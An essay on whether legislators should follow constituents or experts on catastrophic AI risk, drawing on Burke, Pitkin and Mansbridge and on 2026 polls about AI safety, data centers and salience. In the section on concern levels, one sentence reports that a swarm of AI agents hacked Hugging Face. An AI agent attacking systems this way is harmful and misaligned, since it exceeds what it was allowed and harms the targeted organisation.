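# Should Legislators Defer to Constituents or Experts on Catastrophic Technology Risks That Few Voters Think About?

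## What does it mean for a legislator to follow constituents, or to lead them?

Legislators represent their constituents, the residents of the district that elects them, by acting in politics on their behalf. Political theorists have argued for more than two centuries about what a legislator should do when constituents want one thing and the legislator believes another is right. Some modern technologies make the question harder because they carry a small or disputed chance of mass death, which few people other than specialists can judge and few voters think about when they choose a candidate. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the main current case. Nuclear weapons and laboratory work on dangerous pathogens are older ones.

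Suppose a member of the US House of Representatives must vote on a bill that would require developers of frontier AI models to let outside testers look for dangerous abilities in each model before its release. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most of the member's constituents would support the bill if a pollster asked them, but few have thought about it and few will remember the vote at the next election, though the AI companies will. Some specialists say the tests could prevent a disaster, while others say they would catch little and delay useful products. The member cannot fully check either claim. Should the member vote as constituents would want, defer to specialists, or rely on his or her own judgment?

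### Burke and the voters of Bristol

Theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as their constituents want even against their own judgment, from trustees, who vote on their own judgment of their constituents' or the public's interest. The best-known defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, which he gave on 3 November 1774, just after winning one of the city's two seats in the House of Commons. Henry Cruger, who won the other seat, had spoken first in favour of "instructions", binding orders from constituents on how a member should vote, and Burke rejected them.

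Burke thought a member of Parliament should give great weight to his constituents' wishes, hear their opinions gladly and consider them seriously, and always put their interest before his own. But he also thought the member owed them his own judgment, and he told the voters that a member who gave it up whenever they disagreed "betrays, instead of serving you". He accepted that the constituents' will ought to prevail if government were a matter of will, but he held that legislation is a matter of reason, and he asked what sort of reason it could be in which "the determination precedes the discussion". If constituents could bind him with instructions, the people who reached the conclusion might be three hundred miles from the people who heard the arguments. Burke also held that Parliament was the assembly of one nation, not a meeting of ambassadors from rival interests, so a member should not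 act on a hasty local opinion that plainly harmed the rest of the country.

Distance from the legislature matters less now that a constituent can watch a committee hearing on AI from home. But very few will, and the member will probably hear arguments that most of the district never hears. Burke's point about debate therefore still has some force, provided the member listens. A member who votes after reading a one-page staff summary has no better claim to have deliberated than a constituent who has read the same page.

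Burke acted on the principle, and by 1780 he could not hold the seat. P. T. Underdown's local history *Bristol and Burke* (1961) describes three quarrels with Burke's constituents. In 1778 Burke supported proposals to relax restrictions on Irish trade, which Bristol's merchants saw as a threat to their own trade. Their organisation, the Society of Merchant Venturers, held meetings, petitioned Parliament and wrote to every city and borough in the kingdom. Some of Burke's closest friends joined the critics. Burke declined to come to Bristol to face them and wrote letters lecturing them on the moral issues. In 1780 he supported a bill to soften the law that let creditors keep debtors in prison indefinitely. This time he tried hard to meet the objections, but it did him little good. He had also worked quietly for laws that relieved Catholics of legal penalties, and some constituents thought Parliament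 had passed them too hastily.

Burke's loss of his Bristol seat is weak evidence that voters punish trustees for being trustees. The editor of a modern edition of his speech does attribute the loss to his independence, writing that discontent over the three disputed issues made it obvious that Burke could not win. Underdown gives more weight to other causes. Burke had not visited the city for four years and had almost no election committee. He had also never tried to build a joint organisation with Cruger, which Underdown considers the main reason for the defeat. Opposition to the war in America looked unpatriotic, and the war had bankrupted or impoverished many of Burke's backers. In Underdown's view, the three quarrels "merely put the issue beyond doubt". ECPPEC, a Newcastle University history of elections in the period, instead emphasises the unpopularity in Bristol of Burke's aristocratic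 kind of Whig politics. Underdown's explanation seems the best supported, since it draws on Burke's correspondence and follows the campaign in detail.

Burke withdrew from the Bristol election after a poor first day of polling, and his party leader, Lord Rockingham, found him a seat at Malton, a "pocket borough" that Rockingham controlled. Underdown notes that Burke could be a free agent in his pocket boroughs largely because he and his patrons agreed. Bristol had about 5,000 voters, the third-largest electorate in the kingdom, and they expected their member to answer to them. At Malton, Burke was independent of such voters but dependent on a patron, which is hardly the kind of independence his speech defended.

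### The case for the delegate

The case for acting as a delegate starts from the premise that all citizens must obey the laws and have an equal claim to a say in them. A member who sets aside what constituents want replaces the views of several hundred thousand people with the view of one. Winning an election does not make that person better informed about AI, since candidates do not have to demonstrate any knowledge of the subject to enter Congress.

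Another argument for following constituents rests on consent. On this view, constituents lend legislators their authority, and a legislator who acts against their clear wishes acts without it. The argument is especially strong when many people could die. Even a surgeon with excellent judgment needs the patient's consent to a dangerous operation, and a reckless AI policy would put constituents' own lives at risk.

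Constituents may also want to instruct their legislators because they distrust them. Cruger's supporters in Bristol, who were largely artisans, had tried without success to instruct the city's previous members to vote for parliamentary reform. They also wanted to limit the number of "placemen", members who held paid government posts, and to keep pensioners and contractors out of the Commons. These demands were connected, because if the government can buy a member's judgment, constituents have good reason to prefer a vote that they control. But Underdown reports that while Cruger sat for Bristol, he was supplying the War Office with information about America and drawing a government pension of £500 a year. A promise to obey constituents does not guarantee loyalty to them, although the episode does suggest that the radicals were right to be suspicious.

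Americans had the same dispute when they debated their new constitution. At the New York ratifying convention of 1788, Melancton Smith feared that a small House with large districts would fill with wealthy and eminent men who knew little of how ordinary people lived, and Alexander Hamilton defended the plan. De Maio and Muzzio's *The will of the Community* traces the two views of representation from that convention into later fights over city government and the apportionment of legislative seats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* treats James Madison as the thinker closest to the delegate position. Madison warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." His warning applies to anyone who would hand AI policy to wise legislators, because institutions also have to work when the legislators are ordinary.

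A defender of delegates can also answer Burke's complaint that instructed members decide before they debate. Constituents can debate too, and they can instruct a member on an aim, such as checking powerful AI systems before release, while leaving the clauses of the bill to the member. This reply weakens Burke's argument considerably, but it assumes that constituents have settled on an aim.

### Independence with an explanation

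Hanna Pitkin, an American political theorist, called the dispute the mandate-independence controversy in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She argued that both sides are right about the meaning of "representation." To represent people is to make them present in some sense although they are absent. A legislator who merely relays constituents' wishes is not really acting, while one who disregards their wishes does not make them present at all and is simply a ruler.

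Pitkin left the tension in place. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the position, representatives must promote their constituents' interest while treating them as capable of judgment of their own, and must act so that constituents do not object to what is done in their name. A member may act without instructions, but one whose votes are persistently at odds with constituents' wishes must explain to them why what they want would not serve their interests. A member who votes against the testing bill because a donor dislikes it and then says nothing fails this standard. A member may still vote against the bill, despite its popularity, if the member can show constituents that the tests would make them less safe or cost them more than they would gain.

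Burke did rather badly by Pitkin's standard on Irish trade. He explained himself in letters whose arguments may have been good, and Underdown thinks he was ahead of his time on all three issues, but he refused to visit his constituents.

According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, however, Pitkin never adequately specifies how to identify constituents' objective interests, and her theory needs such a method to determine when a representative has gone wrong. This problem is serious in the case of AI. Everybody in the district has an interest in not dying, and most have an interest in cheaper medicine and better-paid work. Whether the bill serves those interests on balance depends on how likely a disaster is and how well the tests work, and specialists dispute both. Pitkin's standard can require a member to give honest reasons, but the member still needs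 another source for the facts behind them.

### Whose judgment?

Andrew Rehfeld's 2009 article *Representation Rethought* separates three questions that the terms "delegate" and "trustee" combine. The first is whether the lawmaker seeks the good of all or of a part, such as one district. The second is whether the lawmaker relies on his or her own judgment or somebody else's. The third is whether the lawmaker is more or less responsive to sanctions, usually the prospect of losing the next election. Each question has two possible answers, so there are eight types of lawmaker rather than the two in the usual debate.

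These distinctions show why choosing between constituents and experts is different from choosing between the roles of delegate and trustee. Deferring to experts means adopting their conclusion because they hold it, without being able to check it fully. A member who does this resembles a delegate, since both rely on someone else's judgment, though a delegate follows constituents. A trustee in Burke's strict sense would defer to neither group. Burke said that a member should not sacrifice his judgment "to any man, or to any set of men living", which would include a panel of computer scientists.

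Five members might all vote for the testing bill, for quite different reasons:

| Why the member votes for the bill | Whose good? | Whose judgment? | Do sanctions matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The district favours it, and the member fears losing the seat | The district's | Constituents' | A great deal |
| The member has studied the evidence, thinks the country would be safer, and is about to retire | The nation's | The member's own | Very little |
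| A panel of specialists recommends it, and the member, also about to retire, accepts their conclusion | The nation's | Specialists' | Very little |
| Specialists warn that an accident would ruin the district's main industry, and the member fears the voters' blame | The district's | Specialists' | A great deal |
| The member personally expects the tests to attract laboratories and jobs to the district, and wants the credit | The district's | The member's own | A great deal |

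The first member is the textbook delegate and the second the textbook trustee. The other three fit neither description well. Two of them defer to experts but have little else in common, and one of those two is as anxious about re-election as any delegate. So an argument for listening to experts does not establish that a member should be indifferent to voters. Democratic control does not require members to ignore experts either, since constituents may instruct a member to follow specialists on a technical subject.

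A trustee may also decide that other people are better placed to judge, as nearly everyone does with structural engineers. The legislator then chooses whom to believe and relies on their judgment of the issue itself. Whether this is reasonable depends on how well a non-specialist can recognise a reliable expert, which is a separate and difficult question. Even a legislator who trusts the specialists' estimate of a danger still has to decide how much danger to accept and what to give up to reduce it, which the specialists' training does not settle.

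### The next election and the member's own compass

Legislators consider the next election as well as the last one. Jane Mansbridge's *Rethinking Representation* (2003) starts from the traditional model, which she calls promissory representation, where candidates make promises and voters later judge whether the winner kept them. This model gives the member in the example no guidance if the campaign never addressed AI testing.

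In anticipatory representation, the member acts on what voters will approve of at the next election, whatever they think today, and may try to change that future opinion by explaining the issue in the meantime. On the testing bill, a member might reason that few voters will care about the vote if nothing goes wrong, but that if an AI system causes a disaster, they will want to know who opposed the tests. A vote for the bill then looks like a low-risk way to avoid blame. But a member who thinks a disaster before the next election is very unlikely may give more weight to the companies' anger, which is certain and immediate. In both cases the member is predicting voters' approval, so voters' safety affects the decision only to the extent that they will notice it.

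In gyroscopic representation, members act on the convictions, principles and common sense for which voters chose them, much as a gyroscope keeps its direction without outside correction. Mansbridge's *Clarifying the Concept of Representation* (2011), a response to Rehfeld, proposed replacing the trustee with a "selection model" built around such members, who are relatively self-reliant in judgment and relatively unmoved by sanctions. Voters focus on choosing someone who already wants what they want, so they need to spend less effort on watching and punishing. Members must still account for what they do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two forms that Mansbridge gives this duty. In narrative accountability the representative explains and constituents listen, while in deliberative accountability both sides ask and answer questions and so find out whether they still agree.

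The selection model suits issues that nobody foresaw, and it is probably the most natural defence of a member who acts on AI before voters ask. Voters may have chosen the member for general caution or a general dislike of regulation, and either trait bears on the testing bill, but hardly any chose the member for views about AI. Their choice therefore gives some warrant for the member's vote on the bill, but much less than on taxes or abortion, where they knew the member's position.

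Mansbridge also identifies surrogate representation, in which a legislator acts for people in other districts. This form suits dangers that cross district lines, such as a dangerous AI system that could mostly harm people who had no vote in electing the legislators who allowed its release. According to Mansbridge, none of these three forms meets the standard of democratic accountability that theorists devised for promises. Each needs its own criteria, which concern the quality of debate across the whole system more than how closely one member matches one district. That position is reasonable, but it makes it harder for a voter to say that a particular legislator has failed.

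### Silence and irreversible loss

Salience is how much an issue weighs in people's attention and votes, regardless of which side they take. Burke's constituents gave early evidence that attention does not track importance. In 1775, with war approaching in America, Burke got Parliament to lower a duty on imported maize and received a public letter of thanks. A Quaker supporter, James Harford, told him that people often win popular applause "more by trifles" than by much more important matters.

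The classic debate is about constituents who want something and say so, as the merchants did with Burke on Ireland. On a low-salience issue the member hears little, and that silence may mean that constituents are indifferent or that they assume someone competent is dealing with it. A poll can reveal which side they would take, but not how much they care or whether they would hold the view after hearing the trade-offs. People with a direct stake do write, call and visit, so a member who tries to be a faithful delegate can easily end up representing only them.

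Pitkin's theory applies better than the simple idea of a delegate when constituents have expressed no view. Under her theory, a legislator can represent people who have not yet formed a wish, as long as they are capable of forming one and the legislator is ready to respond when they do. This leaves room for leadership on new problems and in emergencies. The member may vote for or against the tests before the district has formed an opinion, but may not use the district's inattention to avoid accountability.

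Elections are a weak check on how legislators handle catastrophic technology risk, the chance that a technology causes deaths or damage on a national or global scale. Voters control officials largely in retrospect, by keeping those who did well and removing those who did badly. This works tolerably when results appear within a few years and a new majority can repair the damage. Suppose that without tests the chance of an AI disaster is 1 percent a year. Over a two-year House term, voters would see no disaster about 98 times in 100, and a member who had carelessly blocked the tests would look as sensible as one who had blocked them after careful study. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18 percent. By then many of those responsible would have left office long ago, and a new majority could not reverse the deaths.

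Congress can repeal a testing rule that proves useless, but it can't reverse a mass death. Opponents of the bill can fairly reply that delay is sometimes irreversible too, for example when a patient dies before a useful treatment arrives. Still, voters usually judge officials after they act, and that form of accountability is unreliable when a decision could lead to mass death. For constituents to have a real chance to object, the member has to explain the vote before casting it.

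## What do constituents think about AI risk, and does it affect their votes?

Pollsters asked Americans about AI almost every week before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and large majorities favoured stricter rules. A member of Congress could therefore have easily found out which side constituents would take on the testing bill. It is harder to establish how much AI affected people's votes. The share of voters who treated it as important ranged from 1 percent to 81 percent, depending on the question.

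### Which side constituents take

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 percent of American adults would hold AI developers to independent standards on safety even at the price of slower progress, and only 9 percent would not. The poll of 1,202 adults, conducted between 24 and 27 September, also found that 81 percent would put safety ahead of innovation, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Because the question on standards mentions slower development, the answer is more useful to a legislator than simple approval of safety would be, though few respondents could say how slower development would affect them personally. Quinnipiac's separate release on registered voters, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), reports that 71 percent prefer candidates who support stricter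 AI guardrails.

A six-day Ipsos poll of registered voters for Reuters, which ended on 5 October, got similar answers. Most respondents said Trump and Congress don't take AI risks seriously (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) reports that 57 percent were dissatisfied with the Trump administration, including a third of Republicans, and 54 percent were dissatisfied with Congress. Support for stricter government regulation was 80 percent among Democrats and 61 percent among Republicans.

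The parties also differ in degree on the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, conducted from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, and only 8 percent too slowly. Seventy-six percent of Democrats thought it was developing too quickly, compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

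One survey asked about a policy close to the testing bill. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters that the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, conducted on 10 and 11 June. Respondents chose between two positions. Requiring companies to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models, specifically to keep AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, beat no regulation by 78 percent to 8 and a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66 to 21. The first margin probably exaggerates support, because the losing option left all responsibility with users, and few people will choose that when the alternative promises to prevent bioweapons. The 65 to 22 preference for required over voluntary review is more informative, because both options involve somebody checking the models.

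Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals, which aimed at innovation or safety, relied on government or companies, and operated nationally or internationally. This method makes it harder for a flattering description to determine the result. Across the seven countries, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when it aimed at safety, about four times the effect of either other feature. Americans were among those who most strongly preferred safety, and they also preferred government to company control.

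The 12-point gap is much smaller than the 78 to 8 split, but the two figures measure different things. Every proposal in the experiment was some form of regulation, and respondents rated even the less popular features above the midpoint. The experiment therefore shows which aim people favour among rules they would mostly accept. It dealt with AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, so it bears only indirectly on testing for catastrophic abilities. Left-right ideology did not affect the preferences. Respondents who combined high education, high income and a managerial or professional job put less weight on safety than everyone else, so a member of Congress who judges opinion by the people they meet at work may well underestimate the district's caution.

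Public preferences are less clear on how the United States should deal with other countries. In the September poll, 69 percent agreed that staying ahead of China was important (Claims Journal), but it is unclear how they would rank that against safety. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, December 2025) reports a Fox News poll that made voters choose. Eight in ten preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In a second Fox News poll, in May 2026, respondents split 51 to 49 on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act alone (Fox News 2026). American respondents in the Lundgren and Tallberg experiment showed no clear preference on this either. A member who wants to follow constituents therefore has fairly good guidance on domestic safety rules but very little on an international treaty.

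### How much AI weighs in their votes

Polls from the same autumn give different figures for AI's salience because they asked different questions. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October in which 35 percent named AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy, 84 for the cost of living, 69 for health care and 64 for the Iran war. These percentages probably describe registered voters, because EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026) gives 62 percent for the war among all adults.

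Other pollsters also found that voters rank the economy first. In a Pew Research Center survey, 84 percent of registered voters called it very important to their vote (Hartig 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Gallup's leading issues were the economy, health care and the Iran war (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Gallup also asked about the construction of data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI systems run on, and 30 percent of registered voters called it extremely important to their vote, according to EconoTimes.

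After the election, Brent Buchanan, chief executive of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, gave a far lower figure, telling a *Newsweek* webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). This oral summary deserves less weight than a published table, but it fits with the August results from Ipsos (2026), which asked 1,215 adults to name the single most important problem facing the country. AI was not on the list, and all the answers under "other" came to only 7 percent.

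| Pollster and date | What respondents did | Result for AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainey Center, a policy organisation | Rated the importance of a candidate's plan for AI regulation and job protection | 81% essential or important | No competing issue |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Named all the issues that were among the most important to their vote | 35% | Economy 85% |
| Gallup, October 2026 | Rated how important each issue was to their vote | 30% extremely important (data-center construction) | Iran 47% |
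| Ipsos, August 2026 | Chose one most important problem | Not listed; "other" 7% | Economy and jobs 22% |
| Cygnal, after the election | Said what drove their vote | 1% | AI came last |

The AP-NORC question let people name several issues. The five percentages above add up to 337, so the average respondent named more than three of the five. The Ipsos question allowed only one answer, so the same opinions can produce a much lower figure for AI. If 35 of a district's 100 voters care about AI, but 34 of those 35 care more about something else, AI will get 35 percent on the first kind of question and 1 percent on the second. Only 1 percent of Ipsos respondents chose public health and disease as the most important problem, which is not good evidence that Americans are indifferent to a pandemic.

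An unfamiliar subject is even less likely to be mentioned in response to an open question with no list, because respondents have to think of it unprompted. At the other extreme, a pollster can ask about the issue by itself. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports for the Rainey Center that 81 percent of voters consider it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. That question doesn't ask voters to weigh AI against other issues, and it adds job protection, which hardly anyone opposes. A forced choice between two policies, like those in the AI Policy Institute's survey, does not measure salience, because someone who had never thought about AI before the interview counts as much as someone who thinks about nothing else. Quinnipiac's finding that 71 percent prefer candidates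 who favour stricter guardrails doesn't show salience either, since people can prefer a candidate on this issue and still vote for the opponent because of other issues.

For a member worried about re-election, the single-answer figures come closest to measuring the electoral threat. They may still understate how much people care, because an issue can hardly decide a vote if the candidates do not offer a choice on it. In the October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, Ipsos (2026) asked a random half of 2,545 adults which party they trusted more on AI, and 49 percent answered neither, compared with 29 percent on the economy. The Cygnal poll also suggests that voters wanted something done. According to Mills, when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after winning, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

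### Data centers and the local vote

Voters decided an AI-related question directly on 3 November, when 41 local contests were held on data center ballot measures. The side opposing development won 40. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for data centers and other developments. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who took part in the webinar, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

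The places that held such votes are not a random sample of the country, since a measure tends to reach the ballot where people are already angry. National support was lower, with 56 percent of voters and 43 percent of Republicans favoring limits on building data centers in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. National opposition to a nearby data center is stronger and has grown. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65 percent of adults opposed one in their own community in Quinnipiac's March poll, and Claims Journal puts the September figure at 72 percent.

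People who oppose data centers mostly cite local concerns. In the March poll, 72 percent cited electricity costs and 64 percent cited water use. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53 percent of Americans are extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) describes a campaign advert in Pennsylvania, where voters were already unhappy about utility bills and jobs. In the advert, Paige Cognetti, a Democratic candidate for the House, reminded voters of big companies that had "left us with their mess to clean up."

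These reasons suggest that the ballot measures had little to do with catastrophe. A county that blocks a data center protects its water and perhaps its residents' utility bills, but the developer can build elsewhere, and the AI model will be no safer. Persily argued, however, that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, similarly found voters angry less about any specific use of AI than about a world that felt "less and less in their control". In Buchanan's focus groups, some participants called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. So some of the opposition may express a general distrust of AI that voters cannot register elsewhere on the ballot. That distrust could make them receptive to a member who supports the testing bill, but it does not mean they are demanding the bill.

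### Extinction and loss of control by name

When several pollsters asked directly about the worst outcomes, most respondents said they were worried. Quinnipiac University's September poll found 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. In the October poll for Reuters, 62 percent of voters worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many want the government to protect workers.

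Worry about jobs is more common, and probably closer to daily life. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, 22 points more than the share who worried about losing control of it. Fewer saw a threat to workers in foreign labour competition (74 percent) or illegal immigration (60 percent). In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 70 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was self-driving lorries taking jobs, including his own.

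Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The first danger includes catastrophes, such as a terrorist using an AI system to make a pathogen, and the testing bill covers that case as much as it covers a system that escapes control. A member could reasonably conclude that constituents care more about testing whether AI systems help people make weapons than about testing whether they disobey.

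Before the issue became politically prominent, polls in 2023 found that about three-quarters of American voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, with almost no difference between the parties. Concern seems to have become more intense since then. A YouGov poll in 2023 found 18 percent very concerned that AI might end the human race, while Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll found 38 percent very concerned about human survival. The second question is broader, because a threat to survival need not end in extinction, so the true increase is probably smaller than 20 points. By September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans thought AI's risks were very serious.

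The share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives hardly changed between March and September 2026, even though a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) put the share at 55 percent in March, up 11 points from April 2025, and Quinnipiac put it at 53 percent in September. The large increase came before the summer's alarm about rogue agents, which suggests that jobs and education contributed more to it.

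It is less certain how much AI's weight in elections has grown since 2023. AP-NORC included AI in its list of issues in October 2026 and Gallup asked about data centers, which is some evidence of growth, since pollsters do not usually ask about issues they expect nobody to choose. But a list with "AI" as a single item cannot show how many of the 35 percent were thinking of extinction, how many of their electricity bills and how many of their jobs. 商傳媒 reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought AI was an important consideration but said it was not most Americans' chief concern and should not be.

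Data centers are therefore no longer a low-salience issue, at least in places where someone wants to build one. AI in general is still partly low-salience, since a third of voters consider it important but very few vote on it. Catastrophic risk still has little effect on votes, although people pay more attention to it than they did in 2023. A legislator with a data center planned in the district will hear about it at every public meeting, but could vote either way on the testing bill and hear from almost nobody except the companies and the advocacy groups.

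### How settled are these views?

Many people answer survey questions on subjects they have barely considered by forming an opinion on the spot, out of politeness or from whatever the question brings to mind. One sign that people have given a subject little thought is how many say they are unsure or have no opinion when a poll lets them. In Quinnipiac University's poll of registered voters, 16 percent had no opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with 4 percent on the economy. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found 29 percent unsure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, compared with 2 percent unsure about his performance as president.

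Question format also affects the answers considerably. Quinnipiac asked which party would do a better job on AI and counted "no difference" only when the respondent volunteered it. The Democrats led that poll by 42 to 29. When Ipsos offered "neither" as an answer in October, the Democrats led by only 26 to 19. Labow reports a virtual tie of 23 to 21 in the AP-NORC poll, with 39 percent trusting neither party.

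In both polls, the share of people who could or would name a party was about 20 percentage points lower on AI than on the economy. In Quinnipiac's poll, 90 percent of voters named a party on the economy and 71 percent did so on AI. In the Ipsos poll, the shares were 65 and 45 percent. The two polls differ in method and in whom they interviewed, so the agreement is partly luck, but it gives a rough size for the group whose views on AI politics are unformed.

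Wording also affected answers about the pace of AI in polls from September 2026. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which more than half thought slowing it would be good. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said AI was moving too fast. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 77 percent chose either slowing down (47 percent) or stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated (30 percent). Because the questions differed, a member can learn little from the gap between 50 and 77 percent. But none of the polls found close to a majority for going faster, so the direction of opinion looks much clearer than its strength.

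People can also hold mixed views that a single question would miss. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 percent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a technology can do both, but a campaign that reminds people of only one side could shift their answers without changing their beliefs.

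Opinions on policies that would follow a disaster are probably even less firm. The Argument, a magazine, polled voters in 2026 and found support for a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the problems people fear. One of its analysts pointed out that the answer depends on whether respondents imagine a payment of $15,000 or $50,000, and said that public opinion on AI is still forming and that "nothing is stable or stagnant."

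Public support for the testing bill is better established than support for a basic income, because the preference for mandatory checks appears across different wordings, different pollsters and both parties. A delegate can therefore treat independent testing as something constituents want. The polling does not show how long they want the tests to last, which abilities they want covered or whether they want a failed test to block a release. A member who cites the 86 percent figure to support a clause on any of these points is claiming an instruction that constituents have not given.

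## Whom do legislators follow in practice?

A legislator who wants to act as a delegate has to know what constituents think. National polls on AI are easy to find, but pollsters rarely interview enough people in a single House district to give its member a reliable figure. Members and their staff rely on letters, phone calls, meetings and guesses. Political scientists have compared those guesses with surveys since the 1950s and found many of them inaccurate.

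### What legislators know about their districts

Warren Miller and Donald Stokes started this research with *Constituency Influence in Congress* (1963). In 1958 they interviewed House members and a sample of voters in 116 districts, then compared voters' opinions with members' votes and with what members thought those opinions were. The correlation between district opinion and members' votes was nearly 0.6 on civil rights, about 0.3 on social welfare, and slightly below zero on foreign policy. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two lined up perfectly, and 0 that they had no relation.

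On foreign policy, members tended to defer to the president and the administration, which they assumed had better information, and not to independent specialists. Miller and Stokes interviewed few voters in each district, so random error probably made all the links they measured look weaker than they were. Still, foreign policy in 1958 is a reasonable parallel to AI now, since it was technical, dangerous and remote from most people's daily lives.

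Miller and Stokes also thought that members knew their constituents mostly through the people who wrote letters and came to meetings. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, measured how far the resulting picture strays from the truth. They collected 3,765 surveys from state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. The politicians estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with statements such as "Ban assault rifles." The researchers then compared the estimates with constituents' own answers to nearly identical questions in a very large national survey. These are the averages for 2014:

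| Policy | Actual support in the district | Politicians' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Police questioning of suspected undocumented immigrants | 38% | 50% |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% |

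The politicians overestimated support for the conservative position on every issue, by between under 4 and 36 points. Both Democrats and Republicans did this, though Republicans made larger errors. In districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average thought their constituents opposed it by three to one. The politicians' estimates rose steadily with real support from one district to the next, so they had a fair idea of how their district compared with others but were wrong about where its majority lay.

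Broockman and Skovron trace part of the error to who contacts legislators. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office, a gap that had not existed in earlier decades. Broockman and Skovron expect the error to shrink or even reverse if other people start calling. So the bias probably favors whichever group is most active, which in those years was conservatives. Politicians thought opinion on background checks was evenly split, even though support was about as high as support for independent AI safety standards in the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll. A member who hears about AI mainly from companies could misjudge public opinion by a similar amount.

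Members of Congress also depend on senior aides, who turn the office's mail and meetings into a recommendation on each vote. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed these aides in August 2016 and received 101 responses from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6 percent. More than 80 percent of the aides said that constituents' opinions or messages were very or extremely important to their advice. Yet 91 percent underestimated their constituents' support for background checks, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Aides with long experience in Congress did no better than newcomers, and those in close races did little better. The researchers estimated that even aides who expected to win by only two points misjudged support for background checks by about 43 points.

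The aides' own opinions influenced their estimates. Those who favoured a policy thought it more popular than those who opposed it did, with gaps of 17 to 36 points depending on the issue. Alexander Furnas, a political scientist at Northwestern University, described the same habit among unelected elites, including government officials, lobbyists and people in the media, to the Niskanen Center. Lundgren and Tallberg found that well-educated, well-paid professionals were less concerned about safety, and an aide who shares that view may therefore tell the member that voters are unconcerned about AI too.

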